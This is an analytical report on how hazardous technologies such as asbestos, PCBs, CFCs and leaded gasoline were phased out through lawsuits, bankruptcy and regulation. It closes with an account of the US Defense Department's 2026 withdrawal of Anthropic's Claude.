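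Coal is harder to judge. The Glasgow text lacked the features that made the Montreal Protocol effective, including dated limits, trade restrictions and a fund to cover the extra costs. Rich countries promised $8.5 billion to South Africa in 2021 and $20 billion to Indonesia in 2022, mostly as loans and private investment, but the United States withdrew from both deals in 2025. Still, China and India would almost certainly have refused dated limits in 2021, when wind and solar could not yet keep up with their growing demand for electricity. In China they now can, at least in a good year. A limit on new coal plants would therefore cost China much less today than in 2021, though the provinces and companies that build them would still oppose it.

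## What lawsuits and bankruptcies did to hazardous products

A hazardous product can leave the market without a government deadline. In the United States, people injured by a product can sue its manufacturer, and enough successful claims can make the product unprofitable. Lawsuits helped drive asbestos out of American factories long before the 2024 ban. They also led Bayer to remove the weedkiller glyphosate from its American garden products while it was still legal. But lawsuits are a weak deterrent when the harm takes decades to appear.

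### How damages end a product, and why latency weakens them

A profit-maximizing firm stops selling a product when the expected damages, insurance premiums and legal fees exceed the profit it would otherwise make. Legal uncertainty adds to the cost, because insurers either charge more for a risk they can't estimate or refuse to cover it.

Suppose a year's sales earn a firm $60 million and will injure people who later win $1 billion. If the claims came at once, no sensible firm would sell the product. If they come 30 years later, the firm can invest money now to pay them. At a return of 8% a year, it needs

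$1 billion/1.08³⁰ ≈ $99 million

That is still more than the profit, so the firm should stop. But if the disease takes 40 years to appear, as mesothelioma typically does, the claims have a present value of only $46 million and the product is worth selling. Even this calculation assumes that today's managers foresee the claims and care what happens to the firm after they retire.

### Firms that owe more than they own

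A firm also can't pay more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 has as much to lose from an accident that costs $30,000 as from one that costs $100,000. In the example above, if the firm will own only $300 million when the claims arrive, their present cost to it is about $30 million, so it will sell the product even if the disease appears after 30 years.

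The same limit makes firms less careful. Suppose a firm with $30 million could cause an accident that would cost other people $100 million, and a $2 million safety system would cut the chance of the accident from 10% to 5%. The system is worth buying because it prevents $5 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, the system reduces the firm's expected payments by only $1.5 million, so the firm doesn't buy it. Under a negligence rule, a careful firm pays nothing, so the firm buys the system to avoid $3 million in expected payments.

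Firms with few assets also have little reason to insure themselves. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover for a $100,000 loss, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. Governments can make insurance compulsory, so that a firm has to consider the whole expected harm when deciding whether to sell. But Shavell shows that compulsory insurance can make firms less careful if insurers can't observe their precautions. Governments can also require a minimum level of assets, but Shavell warns that this may keep out some firms that ought to be in the business (*Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, 2005).

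### Borel and the asbestos makers' letters

Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until asbestosis disabled him in 1969. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his workmates believed it dissolved in the lungs. "If I had known I would have gotten out of it," he testified. He sued eleven manufacturers in October 1969 and died of mesothelioma and asbestosis before the trial.

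In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), Judge John Minor Wisdom of the Fifth Circuit upheld a jury's award of $79,436 to the widow of Borel, an insulation worker. He accepted that asbestos insulation might be useful enough to justify selling it, but held that workers had a right to decide whether to take the risk. He also held that a manufacturer had to know what an expert would know, keep up with research and test its own products. During Borel's career, none of the manufacturers had warned insulation workers or tested the products' effects on them. Nobody could tell whose dust had made Borel ill, so the court let his widow collect the unpaid part of the award from any of the six companies still in the case.

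Latency had also misled researchers. A 1945 survey of shipyard insulation workers found only three cases of asbestosis and concluded that the work was relatively safe. But 95% of the men had been in the trade for less than ten years, and asbestosis usually takes longer than that to appear.

Borel's lawyers relied on published research that the companies should have read. Lawyers in later cases found more direct evidence of what the companies knew in their own files. In 1935 the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, an asbestos manufacturer, had written to a lawyer at Johns-Manville that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". In 1949 a Johns-Manville doctor advised against telling workers who were not yet disabled that their X-rays showed early asbestosis. These documents made it very hard for the companies to claim that they had not known of the danger.

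### Johns-Manville's bankruptcy and the trusts

By the early 1980s more than 20,000 people had sued over asbestos. Manville, formerly Johns-Manville, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982. Its assets exceeded its ordinary debts by about $1 billion, but it expected asbestos claims to cost about $2 billion. The filing halted the lawsuits against the company, which stayed in business.

Under the plan that took effect in 1988, Manville put cash and most of its shares into a trust, and the court barred victims from suing the company. Anyone who fell ill later also had to apply to the trust. Congress wrote a similar arrangement into bankruptcy law in 1994, and dozens of other companies have used it.

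Trusts usually pay a set amount for each disease, which avoids trials, but nobody knew how many people would apply. Manville's trust ran short of money within two years. It later cut its payments to 10% of each claim's value, and in 2001 to 5%. At that rate, a cancer patient with a claim worth $350,000 receives $17,500. The patient may recover some of the difference by applying to other companies' trusts and suing companies that are still solvent.

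Bankruptcy got Manville out of asbestos. The company sold its Quebec mine in 1983 and concentrated on other products. But the new owners kept the mine running for almost three more decades and sold much of the fibre to countries where sick workers had little chance of suing.

### Where the $70 billion went

RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, estimated in 2005 that about 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims in the United States through 2002, against at least 8,400 companies and other bodies. It estimated that defendants and insurers had spent about $70 billion on the claims over that period.

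| Who received the money | $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants' and insurers' lawyers, and their other legal costs | 21 | 31% |
| Claimants' lawyers, and their other legal costs | 19 | 27% |
| Claimants | 30 | 42% |

Claimants received an average of about $41,000 each after costs. The total cost has kept growing, and the American Academy of Actuaries (2007) cites estimates that it will eventually reach $200–265 billion.

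Legal costs take more than half the money, which is a serious objection to using lawsuits to compensate people. Workers' compensation and other administrative schemes deliver money more cheaply. At least 15 bills in Congress proposed limiting asbestos lawsuits or replacing them with a national fund, but none had passed by late 2005. Delay is another objection, since asbestos bankruptcies took about six years on average, longer than most people with mesothelioma live after diagnosis.

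Another objection is that many claims were weak. By the late 1990s more than 90% of new claims were for conditions other than cancer, and RAND found some evidence that most of these claimants could still carry out everyday activities. But many had scarring on the lungs or their lining, and the law often gave them only a limited time to sue after they learned of it, so they could lose the right to claim if they waited until they were seriously ill. Some courts sensibly let people register a claim early and pursue it only if they became ill.

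Bankruptcy law may also have encouraged weak claims. A trust plan needs support from 75% of current claimants, so a law firm with thousands of clients has more power in the negotiations, whether or not those clients are ill.

At least 73 companies with many asbestos claims had filed for bankruptcy by mid-2004. As the main manufacturers went bankrupt, lawyers turned to companies with weaker links to asbestos, including some in the food and paper industries. *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* (Carroll, Hensler and colleagues, 2005) argues that suing such companies undermines deterrence, because executives who think damages have little to do with their conduct have no reason to change it. This is a good argument about fairness and about care in general, but the suits may have had the opposite effect on asbestos use, since a company that could be sued merely for having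 asbestos on its premises had a strong reason to stop buying it.

### Did lawsuits end American asbestos use?

The dates suggest that lawsuits played a limited role, at least at first, in the decline of American asbestos use, even though use peaked in 1973, the year of the Borel decision.

| Year | US consumption, tons | Lawsuits and rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 803,000 | Borel decision; workplace limit two years old |
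| 1980 | about 360,000 | Manville still two years from bankruptcy |
| 2002 | 7,000 | About 730,000 claimants so far; most uses still legal |
| 2010 | 820 | Most uses still legal |
| 2025 | 50 | Ban issued the year before |

Asbestos consumption fell by more than half before the first large bankruptcy, when there were far fewer claims than later. Workplace exposure limits, early bans on sprayed insulation and publicity about Irving Selikoff's studies of insulation workers probably account for most of that fall.

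Lawsuits probably mattered more after 1991, when a court struck down most of the first American ban on asbestos but manufacturers continued to abandon it. The US Geological Survey attributed the decline to "health and liability issues". The two are hard to separate because every large verdict also reminded customers of the danger.

Virta (2003), in *Worldwide asbestos supply and consumption trends from 1900 to 2000*, estimates that world consumption fell by 69% between 1980 and 2000. American consumption fell by about 98% between 1980 and 2002. Few other countries had lawsuits on a scale close to America's, so this rough comparison is consistent with the suits having made a difference, although American rules and incomes differed too. Most likely, regulation and fear of disease started the decline, and liability helped to prevent a recovery.

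### Talc and the "Texas two-step"

Talc and asbestos can form in the same rock, and tens of thousands of people have sued Johnson & Johnson, claiming that its talc baby powder contained asbestos and gave them cancer. The company denies both claims. In 2018 a Missouri jury awarded 22 women $4.7 billion, which an appeals court later cut to about $2.1 billion. Johnson & Johnson, which already sold a cornstarch version, announced in 2020 that it would stop selling the talc powder in the United States and Canada, blaming low demand and misinformation. It ended talc powder sales worldwide in 2023. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not propose stricter asbestos tests for talc cosmetics until December 2024, according to the USGS's *Talc and Pyrophyllite* (2026).

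Johnson & Johnson then tried to settle the claims through bankruptcy without going bankrupt itself. Texas law lets a company split in two and assign its debts to one of the resulting companies. In October 2021 Johnson & Johnson used this law to put its talc liabilities into a new subsidiary, which filed for bankruptcy two days later, a maneuver lawyers call a Texas two-step.

Johnson & Johnson tried three times to resolve its talc lawsuits through a subsidiary's bankruptcy, and courts rejected each attempt. In January 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that the subsidiary was not in financial distress, since it could call on about $60 billion from its parent. A judge dismissed a second filing that July. In March 2025 another judge rejected a third plan, worth roughly $9 billion, because of problems with the claimants' vote and because it would have protected too many other parties from lawsuits.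 The company then returned to fighting the claims in court.

Some solvent companies can still escape in this way despite these rulings. Georgia-Pacific, a maker of building products, split off its asbestos liabilities in 2017, and claimants were still waiting for payment eight years later. A firm can gain from such a delay even if its plan eventually fails. At a discount rate of 8% a year, delaying payment of $1 billion in claims for eight years reduces their present value to $540 million.

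### PCB verdicts, decades after production ended

Monsanto stopped making PCBs in 1977. In 2021 a jury in Washington State awarded $185 million to three teachers who said PCBs from old light fittings at their school had caused them brain damage. An appeals court overturned the award in 2024, but the state's supreme court restored it in 2025. Other people from the school have won larger awards.

Discounted at 8% a year, a $185 million verdict 44 years away was worth about $6 million in 1977, so it could have had little influence on Monsanto then even if the company had foreseen it. But fear of lawsuits did lead the company to stop selling PCBs for uses such as paint in the early 1970s and to make its remaining customers promise to cover its legal costs. It is now trying to make some of those customers pay.

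### What lawsuits found in company files

The best defence of lawsuits is that they can uncover evidence regulators lack. American courts can force a company to hand over its documents and force its managers to testify under oath. The lawyer Robert Bilott learned about PFOA this way while representing a farmer. A later settlement paid for a health study that regulators had not done, and it linked PFOA to disease.

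Lawsuits contributed less to the science of asbestos. Selikoff had published his main findings before Borel sued, so the company letters showed what manufacturers knew rather than what asbestos does. That evidence still affected how much juries awarded. But companies often settle on condition that their documents stay secret, which prevents regulators and other victims from learning from them.

### Glyphosate and the Supreme Court

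Glyphosate is the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified it as probably causing cancer in people, but the EPA considers this unlikely. Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018, shortly before the first of several large verdicts for people with non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. In 2021 Bayer announced that it would replace glyphosate in its American garden products from 2023, purely to reduce its legal risk. It kept selling glyphosate to farmers.

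This is what the liability model predicts, because most of the claims came from garden users while most of the sales were to farmers. But the case also shows that lawsuits can remove a product whether or not the evidence against it is good. Some of the new garden products contain diquat, which is more poisonous than glyphosate when swallowed and is banned in the European Union. If the EPA is right about glyphosate and cancer, the switch to diquat may well be a regrettable substitution.

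On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court made such lawsuits much harder to win. John Durnell developed lymphoma after using Roundup for two decades, and a Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because Monsanto had not warned him, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026). Federal pesticide law forbids states to set labelling requirements that differ from federal ones. *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* (Hjelmaas, 2026) explains that seven of the nine justices applied this to jury verdicts as well. If the EPA has approved a pesticide's label without a cancer warning, a user can't sue the manufacturer for leaving one out. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued in dissent that adding a warning would not conflict with federal law and that the ruling left Durnell without a remedy, according to NPR's *Supreme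 Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026).

The ruling doesn't block every claim. It covers warnings that the EPA has found unnecessary after assessing the data, as the law firm Wiley notes in *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA's Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026). People were still filing new Roundup claims in July, and a judge had given preliminary approval to a $7.25 billion class settlement.

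The ruling is defensible because a national regulator can weigh all the research, while juries in different states may reach opposite conclusions from the same studies. But it also protects manufacturers when the regulator is wrong. Borel won because the manufacturers had failed to warn him, and under a similar federal law an approved label could have defeated his claim. Dechert (2026), another law firm, expects the court's reasoning to extend to over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods. The effect on cosmetics such as talc powder is less certain, since the FDA doesn't approve their labels before sale.

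## Comparing the cases: evidence of harm, time taken and conditions for success

Courts and regulators needed evidence of harm before they acted, and some kinds of evidence were much more useful to them than others. Ideal evidence is specific to one technology, appears soon after exposure, can be measured by people independent of the producer, and is easy for the public to understand. The main kinds of evidence are ranked below, with 0 to 2 points for each property.

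| Signal | Specific | Quick | Independent | Easy to show | Total | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths at tetraethyl lead plants, 1923–24 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Local bans that didn't last |
| Thin eggshells in birds of prey, 1967 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | US ban on farm use, 1972 |
| Blood lead falling with gasoline lead, 1976–80 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | Much lower US limits, 1985 |
| Antarctic ozone hole, 1985–87 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
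| PCBs in wildlife, 1966 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | US ban on manufacture, passed 1976 |
| PFOS in blood-bank samples, late 1990s | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3M's withdrawal, 2000 |
| Deaths of insulation workers, 1964 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 | US workplace limit, 1971 |
| Mercury from small-scale gold mining | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | No dated limit |

The scores are rough judgments and don't predict how quickly governments acted. The factory deaths had all four properties but led to no lasting action, because they showed what the concentrated additive did to workers, while the dispute was about what exhaust did to everyone else. The industry could promise safer factories and keep selling the fuel. Asbestos companies used a similar argument for decades. The claim that asbestos disease came from past working conditions and was less likely in future goes back to 1906, according to *Twelve late lessons*, a chapter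 in the European Environment Agency's 2001 collection of case histories. It then took decades to show that each small improvement was inadequate. A good signal therefore also has to come from the exposure that the regulator wants to stop.

Most of these signals came before the first major restriction. The blood-lead survey is an exception, because it began three years after the EPA issued its health rule in 1973. The ozone hole is an intermediate case, because the negotiators in Montreal knew about it but did not yet know its cause. Evidence that only confirms a decision can still protect it from reversal. The blood-lead results helped protect the lead limits when the Reagan administration reviewed them.

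For PCBs and PFOS, the signal was their presence in animals or people, and proof of illness came later. The European Environment Agency sees warnings even earlier for CFCs, PCBs and the fuel additive MTBE, because people knew enough at the outset about how new, long-lasting and easily dispersed they were. These properties are a good reason to monitor a substance closely but a weak reason to ban it, since a ban on CFCs in 1930 would have kept ammonia and sulphur dioxide in people's kitchens as refrigerants.

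### How long the phase-outs took

The time a phase-out takes depends heavily on which date starts the clock.

| | First credible evidence | First major restriction | End of legal production or use | Removal of the installed stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline | 1924 | 1973 (US) | 1996 (US roads), 2021 (roads worldwide) | Within months, except for lead in soil |
| CFCs | 1974 | 1978 (US) | 1996 (rich countries), 2010 (world) | No date |
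| DDT | 1962 | 1972 (US) | 1972 (most US farming); still legal against malaria | Little to remove, though residues last for years |
| Asbestos | 1898 | 1985 (Britain) | 1999 (Britain), 2005 (EU); still legal elsewhere | No date |
| PCBs | 1937 | 1976 (US) | 1979 (US), about 1993 (world) | Goal of 2028, out of reach |
| Lead water pipes | Roman times | 1986 (US) | 1986 (new pipe, US) | 2037 for most US cities, 2047 for Chicago |
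| PFOA and PFOS | Late 1990s | 2000 (3M, voluntary) | 2015 (voluntary goal of eight companies) | No date |
| Mercury in gold mining | 1956 | None worldwide | No date | Miners use it up as they work |

Several of these dates are debatable. British rules on factory dust in the 1930s don't count as a major restriction on asbestos, because anyone could still sell and install it. The PCB date comes from animal tests that the European Environment Agency thinks regulators could have taken more seriously as a warning. The mercury date is the year doctors officially identified Minamata disease, although that poisoning came from a factory, not a gold mine. Coal power is missing because people complained about coal smoke centuries before anyone measured coal's effect on the climate, which leaves no sensible starting date.

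The date when harm was first known is least useful for lead pipes. According to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), people have known since Roman times that lead damages the nerves. Counting from then, the American ban on new lead pipe took about two thousand years. Counting from the first strong modern measurement of harm gives a shorter time in every case.

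| | From the first warning | From a later, stronger signal |
|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline, worldwide, to 2021 | 97 years (factory deaths, 1924) | 56 years (Patterson's paper, 1965) |
| Asbestos, Britain, to 1999 | 101 years (Deane's report, 1898) | 35 years (Selikoff's study, 1964) |
| PCBs, US, to 1979 | 42 years (animal tests, 1937) | 13 years (Jensen's discovery, 1966) |
| CFCs, worldwide, to 2010 | 36 years (Molina and Rowland, 1974) | 25 years (ozone hole, 1985) |

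The European Environment Agency's distinction between societal and institutional ignorance helps in choosing between these starting dates. Societal ignorance means that nobody knows of the danger, as with CFCs and ozone before 1974, while institutional ignorance means that somebody knows but the knowledge doesn't reach the people who decide. Leaded gasoline in 1924 was mostly institutional ignorance, because chemists and physiologists had already described the likely harm. The 97 years therefore fairly measure how long the world failed to use what some people knew, but the 56 years are a better guide to how long a phase-out takes once someone has shown that the whole population is exposed.

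Neither figure shows how long it takes to replace the technology, which should be measured from the first major restriction. By that measure, the phase-out took 23 years for leaded gasoline on American roads, 18 for CFCs in rich countries, 14 for asbestos in Britain and 3 for PCB manufacture in the United States. In every case except CFCs, most of the delay came before the first restriction. The American ban on leaded gasoline came 72 years after the factory deaths, and 49 of those years passed before the first national limit. The equivalent period was 87 of 101 years for British asbestos, 39 of 42 for American PCBs and 4 of 22 for CFCs.

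Lock-in still did harm, because the industries that depended on these products helped to delay the first rule. The comparison also leaves out phase-outs that have no end date yet. For example, governments agreed in 2021 to phase down coal power, but nobody can say what share of the delay is over.

### What the finished cases had in common

Six conditions might explain why some phase-outs succeeded. The coding below describes each case roughly as it stood when governments were deciding what to do. The last condition, payments or penalties for reluctant states (or cities, in the case of American lead pipes), does not apply to Britain's decision about its own coal plants.

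| | Workable substitute | Few producers | A producer gains | Clear signal | Small installed stock | Payment or penalties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Ended on roads |
| CFCs | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Legal production ended |
| DDT in farming | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Nearly ended |
| PCBs | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | Production ended |
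| Coal power in Britain | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | – | Ended |
| Lead water pipes in the US | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Millions still in use |
| Asbestos | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | Banned in dozens of countries, still mined |
| PFAS as a group | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Undecided |
| Mercury in gold mining | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Emissions rising |
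| Coal power in China and India | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Use near its record |

The number of producers best separates the finished cases from the unfinished ones. Four of the five finished cases had few producers, and none of the unfinished ones clearly did. (For lead pipes, the number of water systems that have to do the work matters instead.) Officials can inspect a few dozen factories but not millions of miners. Yet a few firms with a lot to lose can also organise effective resistance, as the makers of leaded gasoline did for decades. Having few producers probably delayed the first rule and then made it easier to enforce, which would fit the dates above.

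The uses of mercury covered by the Minamata Convention can be compared more closely, because they involve the same metal and the same treaty. Mercury emissions from chlorine plants have fallen sharply, while those from gold mining have risen. Chlorine plants are far fewer than gold mining sites and already had a mercury-free process. The comparison suggests that both conditions help, but it doesn't show which mattered more. Even together they may not be enough, since a single country blocked an end date for mercury use in PVC production.

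The size of the installed stock had little effect on whether production ended. Governments stopped the production of CFCs and PCBs despite huge stocks of both. But the stock determined how much harm people still faced afterwards.

Payments and penalties mattered most when harm crossed borders. A country that takes lead out of its gasoline protects its own children whatever its neighbours do, while a country that gives up CFCs on its own gets only a small part of the benefit. Research on phase-outs reflects this difference. *Phase-out as a policy approach to address sustainability challenges* (Rinscheid, Trencher and Rosenbloom, 2023) counted the policy instruments mentioned in the titles, abstracts and keywords of published studies. International agreements made up 53% of the mentions in work on ozone but 18% in work on human health. Because these figures count mentions, they don't show which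 instruments worked.

A seventh condition for success may be that the companies making a product don't depend on it. DuPont and 3M each earned only about 2% of their sales from the chemicals they gave up. By contrast, the last maker of tetraethyl lead bribed officials to keep its market, and Brazil's only asbestos producer is still exporting years after the supreme court ruled against the trade. This pattern became apparent only after the cases were over, so it needs testing on other cases.

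### Does a phase-out need a substitute first?

Industries facing a ban often argue that governments should wait until a substitute exists. The ozone treaty is a common example of a phase-out that succeeded because a substitute already existed. Cass Sunstein wrote that American manufacturers had started moving to safe alternatives before the agreement.

Dugoua (2023) tested this account in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*. She listed 14 molecules that experts at the time considered the best candidates to replace CFCs, then searched for their names in American patents and about 1.8 million scientific articles. Few documents mentioned them before 1987, and the numbers rose steeply afterwards.

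Chemical research might have been growing anyway, so Dugoua compared CFC substitutes with hazardous air pollutants such as benzene, which also have many industrial uses but no connection with ozone. Relative to these pollutants, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400% and articles by about 500%. For a closer comparison, she weighted the pollutants to match the substitutes' earlier history, which reduced the estimated increases to about 135% and 180%. The size of the increases is therefore uncertain, but both methods show a large rise.

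Patents on the substitutes rose gradually, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. This suggests that companies had not invented the substitutes earlier and kept them secret, because they would then have rushed to patent them as soon as the treaty made them valuable. Worried customers, another explanation Dugoua considered, are unlikely to have caused the change, because patents on molecules that were not used in consumer appliances rose about as much as the rest.

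Her results are weaker evidence that the treaty itself caused the increase. The ozone hole and the NASA panel's report of March 1988 would have led chemical companies to expect stricter rules even without an agreement in Montreal. The research clearly followed the prospect of regulation, but nobody can say how much of it would have happened under national rules alone.

Sunstein's account is still partly right. Chemists had known these types of molecule since the 1930s, and factories were already making two of the 14, one of them on a large scale. But manufacturers still lacked cheap production methods, safety tests and equipment designed for the new gases. They had started work on substitutes in the late 1970s but stopped around 1981, because they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of a rule that would make anyone pay the difference. The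 European Environment Agency finds the same problem with asbestos and PCBs, whose prices left out the damage they did and so kept better substitutes off the market. If a government waits for a substitute to succeed before regulating, it may therefore wait indefinitely.

The 1978 American ban on CFCs in spray cans seems to have prompted almost no research on the 14 molecules. Spray makers already had cheap alternatives, so they did not need new refrigerants. A rule has to cover the difficult uses to produce substitutes for them.

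Dugoua argues that a modest first target can make a stricter one affordable. Suppose a country gains 40 from each half of a phase-out, and the first half costs 20 and the second 80. The country would refuse a full phase-out, which costs 100 and brings in 80, but would accept the first half. If companies then learned enough to cut the cost of the second half to 30, the country would accept that too. The Montreal Protocol followed this pattern when its members turned the original 50% cut into a full phase-out.

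Some other rules, like the ozone treaty, were set before the technology to meet them was ready. Congress set the 1970 exhaust limits before car makers had catalytic converters ready to sell. Makers of asthma inhalers developed new propellants while their time-limited exemptions from the CFC ban were running out. But in each case engineers had promising candidates to work on, and the CFC rules allowed exemptions in case the work took too long.

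Without those safeguards, acting before a substitute is proven can go badly. South Africa replaced DDT with an insecticide that local mosquitoes could resist, and malaria came back. Small aircraft still use leaded fuel partly because no replacement is generally accepted. Governments can set an end date before a substitute is ready, but they can rarely enforce that date for an essential use until a substitute works.

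A good substitute is also not enough to remove a product. Builders can roof a house without asbestos, yet the world still mines roughly a million tons of it a year. *Deliberate decline* (Rosenbloom and Rinscheid, 2020) makes a similar argument about climate policy, which has concentrated on promoting clean technologies. It concludes that innovation alone will not displace deeply locked-in carbon-intensive systems, and that governments may also have to bring about their decline deliberately.

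### How much these cases can prove

Ten cases are very few for testing six conditions. If someone coded each condition in each case by tossing a coin, there would be a 29% chance that at least one condition matched the outcomes in eight or more of the ten cases. Judging what counts as "partly" adds more room for error, because anyone who knows how a case ended may code it to fit.

The cases are also well known. Trencher and colleagues found more than 120 different phase-out targets in the research literature, including dark roofs and battery cages for hens, but noted that researchers tend to study famous examples. Little-known successes and proposals that governments dropped early are easy to miss. Theory doesn't yet make up for these missing cases. *Decline processes in technological innovation systems* proposes four processes that weaken an established technology, including the loss of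 its legitimacy and pressure on firms to leave, but presents them as a starting point because nobody had analysed such processes systematically.

The two *Late lessons* collections have a similar bias. The European Environment Agency chose the 2013 cases on the advice of its editors, its scientific committee and an academy of occupational health specialists that Irving Selikoff had helped to found. It also chose authors who had already studied their subjects extensively, some of whom had been warning about these hazards themselves. Most cases in the two collections are what the agency calls false negatives, in which nobody acted on an early warning.

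To balance this, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms for the 2013 collection. They found only four cases in which governments had regulated a risk that turned out not to justify regulation: saccharin, food irradiation, a crop disease called Southern corn leaf blight, and the swine flu epidemic feared in the United States in 1976. The other 84 included real risks, open questions and alarms that had never led to regulation. The agency concludes that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

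Hansen and Tickner show that critics of regulation often use bad examples. But their count of four false alarms in 88 cases doesn't measure how often warnings prove false, because somebody had already called each of the 88 an overreaction, and some of the unresolved cases may yet turn out to be false alarms. Nobody has counted the warnings that regulators rightly ignored. Without that number, a regulator can't tell from these histories how likely the next warning is to be correct.

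Comparing outcomes across cases also cannot separate causes that occurred together. Between 1985 and 1990, CFC makers faced dramatic evidence of harm, a treaty, trade limits and the prospect of selling patented replacements. Leaded gasoline declined under both a health rule and a separate rule about catalytic converters. The order of events within a case can sometimes separate such causes, as with DuPont's change of position in March 1988.

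## Attempts to withdraw AI systems already in use

Withdrawing an AI system means ending its use, whether or not another AI system replaces it. Few organisations have had to withdraw one they relied on. The US Defense Department did so in 2026, taking about seven months to stop using Anthropic's model, Claude. It gave the same work to other companies' models, so it switched suppliers but kept using AI. Some withdrawals have taken a day, and in others people went back to doing the work themselves.

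### The dispute over Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. It became part of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which the software company Palantir operates. Analysts used Maven to find satellite images and drone footage, then used Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets.

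In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California notes that these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used the model.

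The department argued that a supplier should have no veto over military decisions. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said law and Pentagon policy already barred both uses, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It offered to help the department move to another supplier.

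On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused the Defense Department's final terms, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. He gave the Defense Department and similar agencies six months to do so. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing business with it.

### How long the removal took

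The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after the order, so the military had to replace Claude while using it in a war.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the order | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 7 | The department's chief information officer orders removal within 180 days |
| 17 March | 18 | An official says that the move will take more than a month to begin |
| 27 August | 181 | Hegseth's six-month deadline passes |
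| 10 September | 195 | Michael says that about 90% of the work has moved |
| 5 October | 220 | The department says that it has stopped using Anthropic's products |

The March order described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) set a deadline of 2 September, slightly later than Hegseth's. The official quoted in Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) was Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, speaking about operations in Iran. Ten start-ups backed by one investment firm acted sooner and had begun replacing Claude in their defence work within days, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

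Accounts of the last few weeks conflict. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael as saying that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". But several people told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in late September for intelligence and operations against Iran. The BBC's report, reprinted by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, also includes the department's 5 October statement that it had stopped, which the department confirmed to MeriTalk.

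Both accounts could be partly true, because the remaining 10% of the work may have included some operations. But the BBC's sources said Claude was still widely used, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's figure. Michael had an interest in reporting progress, and some of the sources were contractors who may have had their own interests.

Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed that these models are "not just plug and play". Integration was probably the main difficulty, but the war may also have caused delay, since commanders are reluctant to change tools during operations. Even so, 220 days is much shorter than the phase-outs of hazardous chemicals, which took years even after the first restriction. The department alone controlled its systems and could buy a similar product from several other companies.

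### What replaced Claude

Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May, xAI, Google and six other technology companies had agreed to supply AI for classified systems. Michael said Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He was defending his own decision, and nobody has published a test of how well the new models do the same work.

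The switch resembles a refrigerator factory buying its CFC-12 from a different manufacturer. The switch shows how hard it is to leave one supplier, but the department never had to learn to work without AI. Michael also said that relying on one model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. Having several suppliers should make it easier to drop any one of them, but it also gives the department less reason to keep staff who could do the work without a model.

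### Why the courts disagreed

The department had acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked one of the designations and the president's order, and the government's purchasing agency put Anthropic back on its lists. On 27 August she ruled for the company, finding that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

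Lin also found little evidence of a security risk. The government had conceded that Anthropic could not access Claude once the department installed it in a national security system. Days before the order, Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security and force it to supply Claude, which he was unlikely to have done if he thought the company was a saboteur. Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but not that it could impose such broad penalties.

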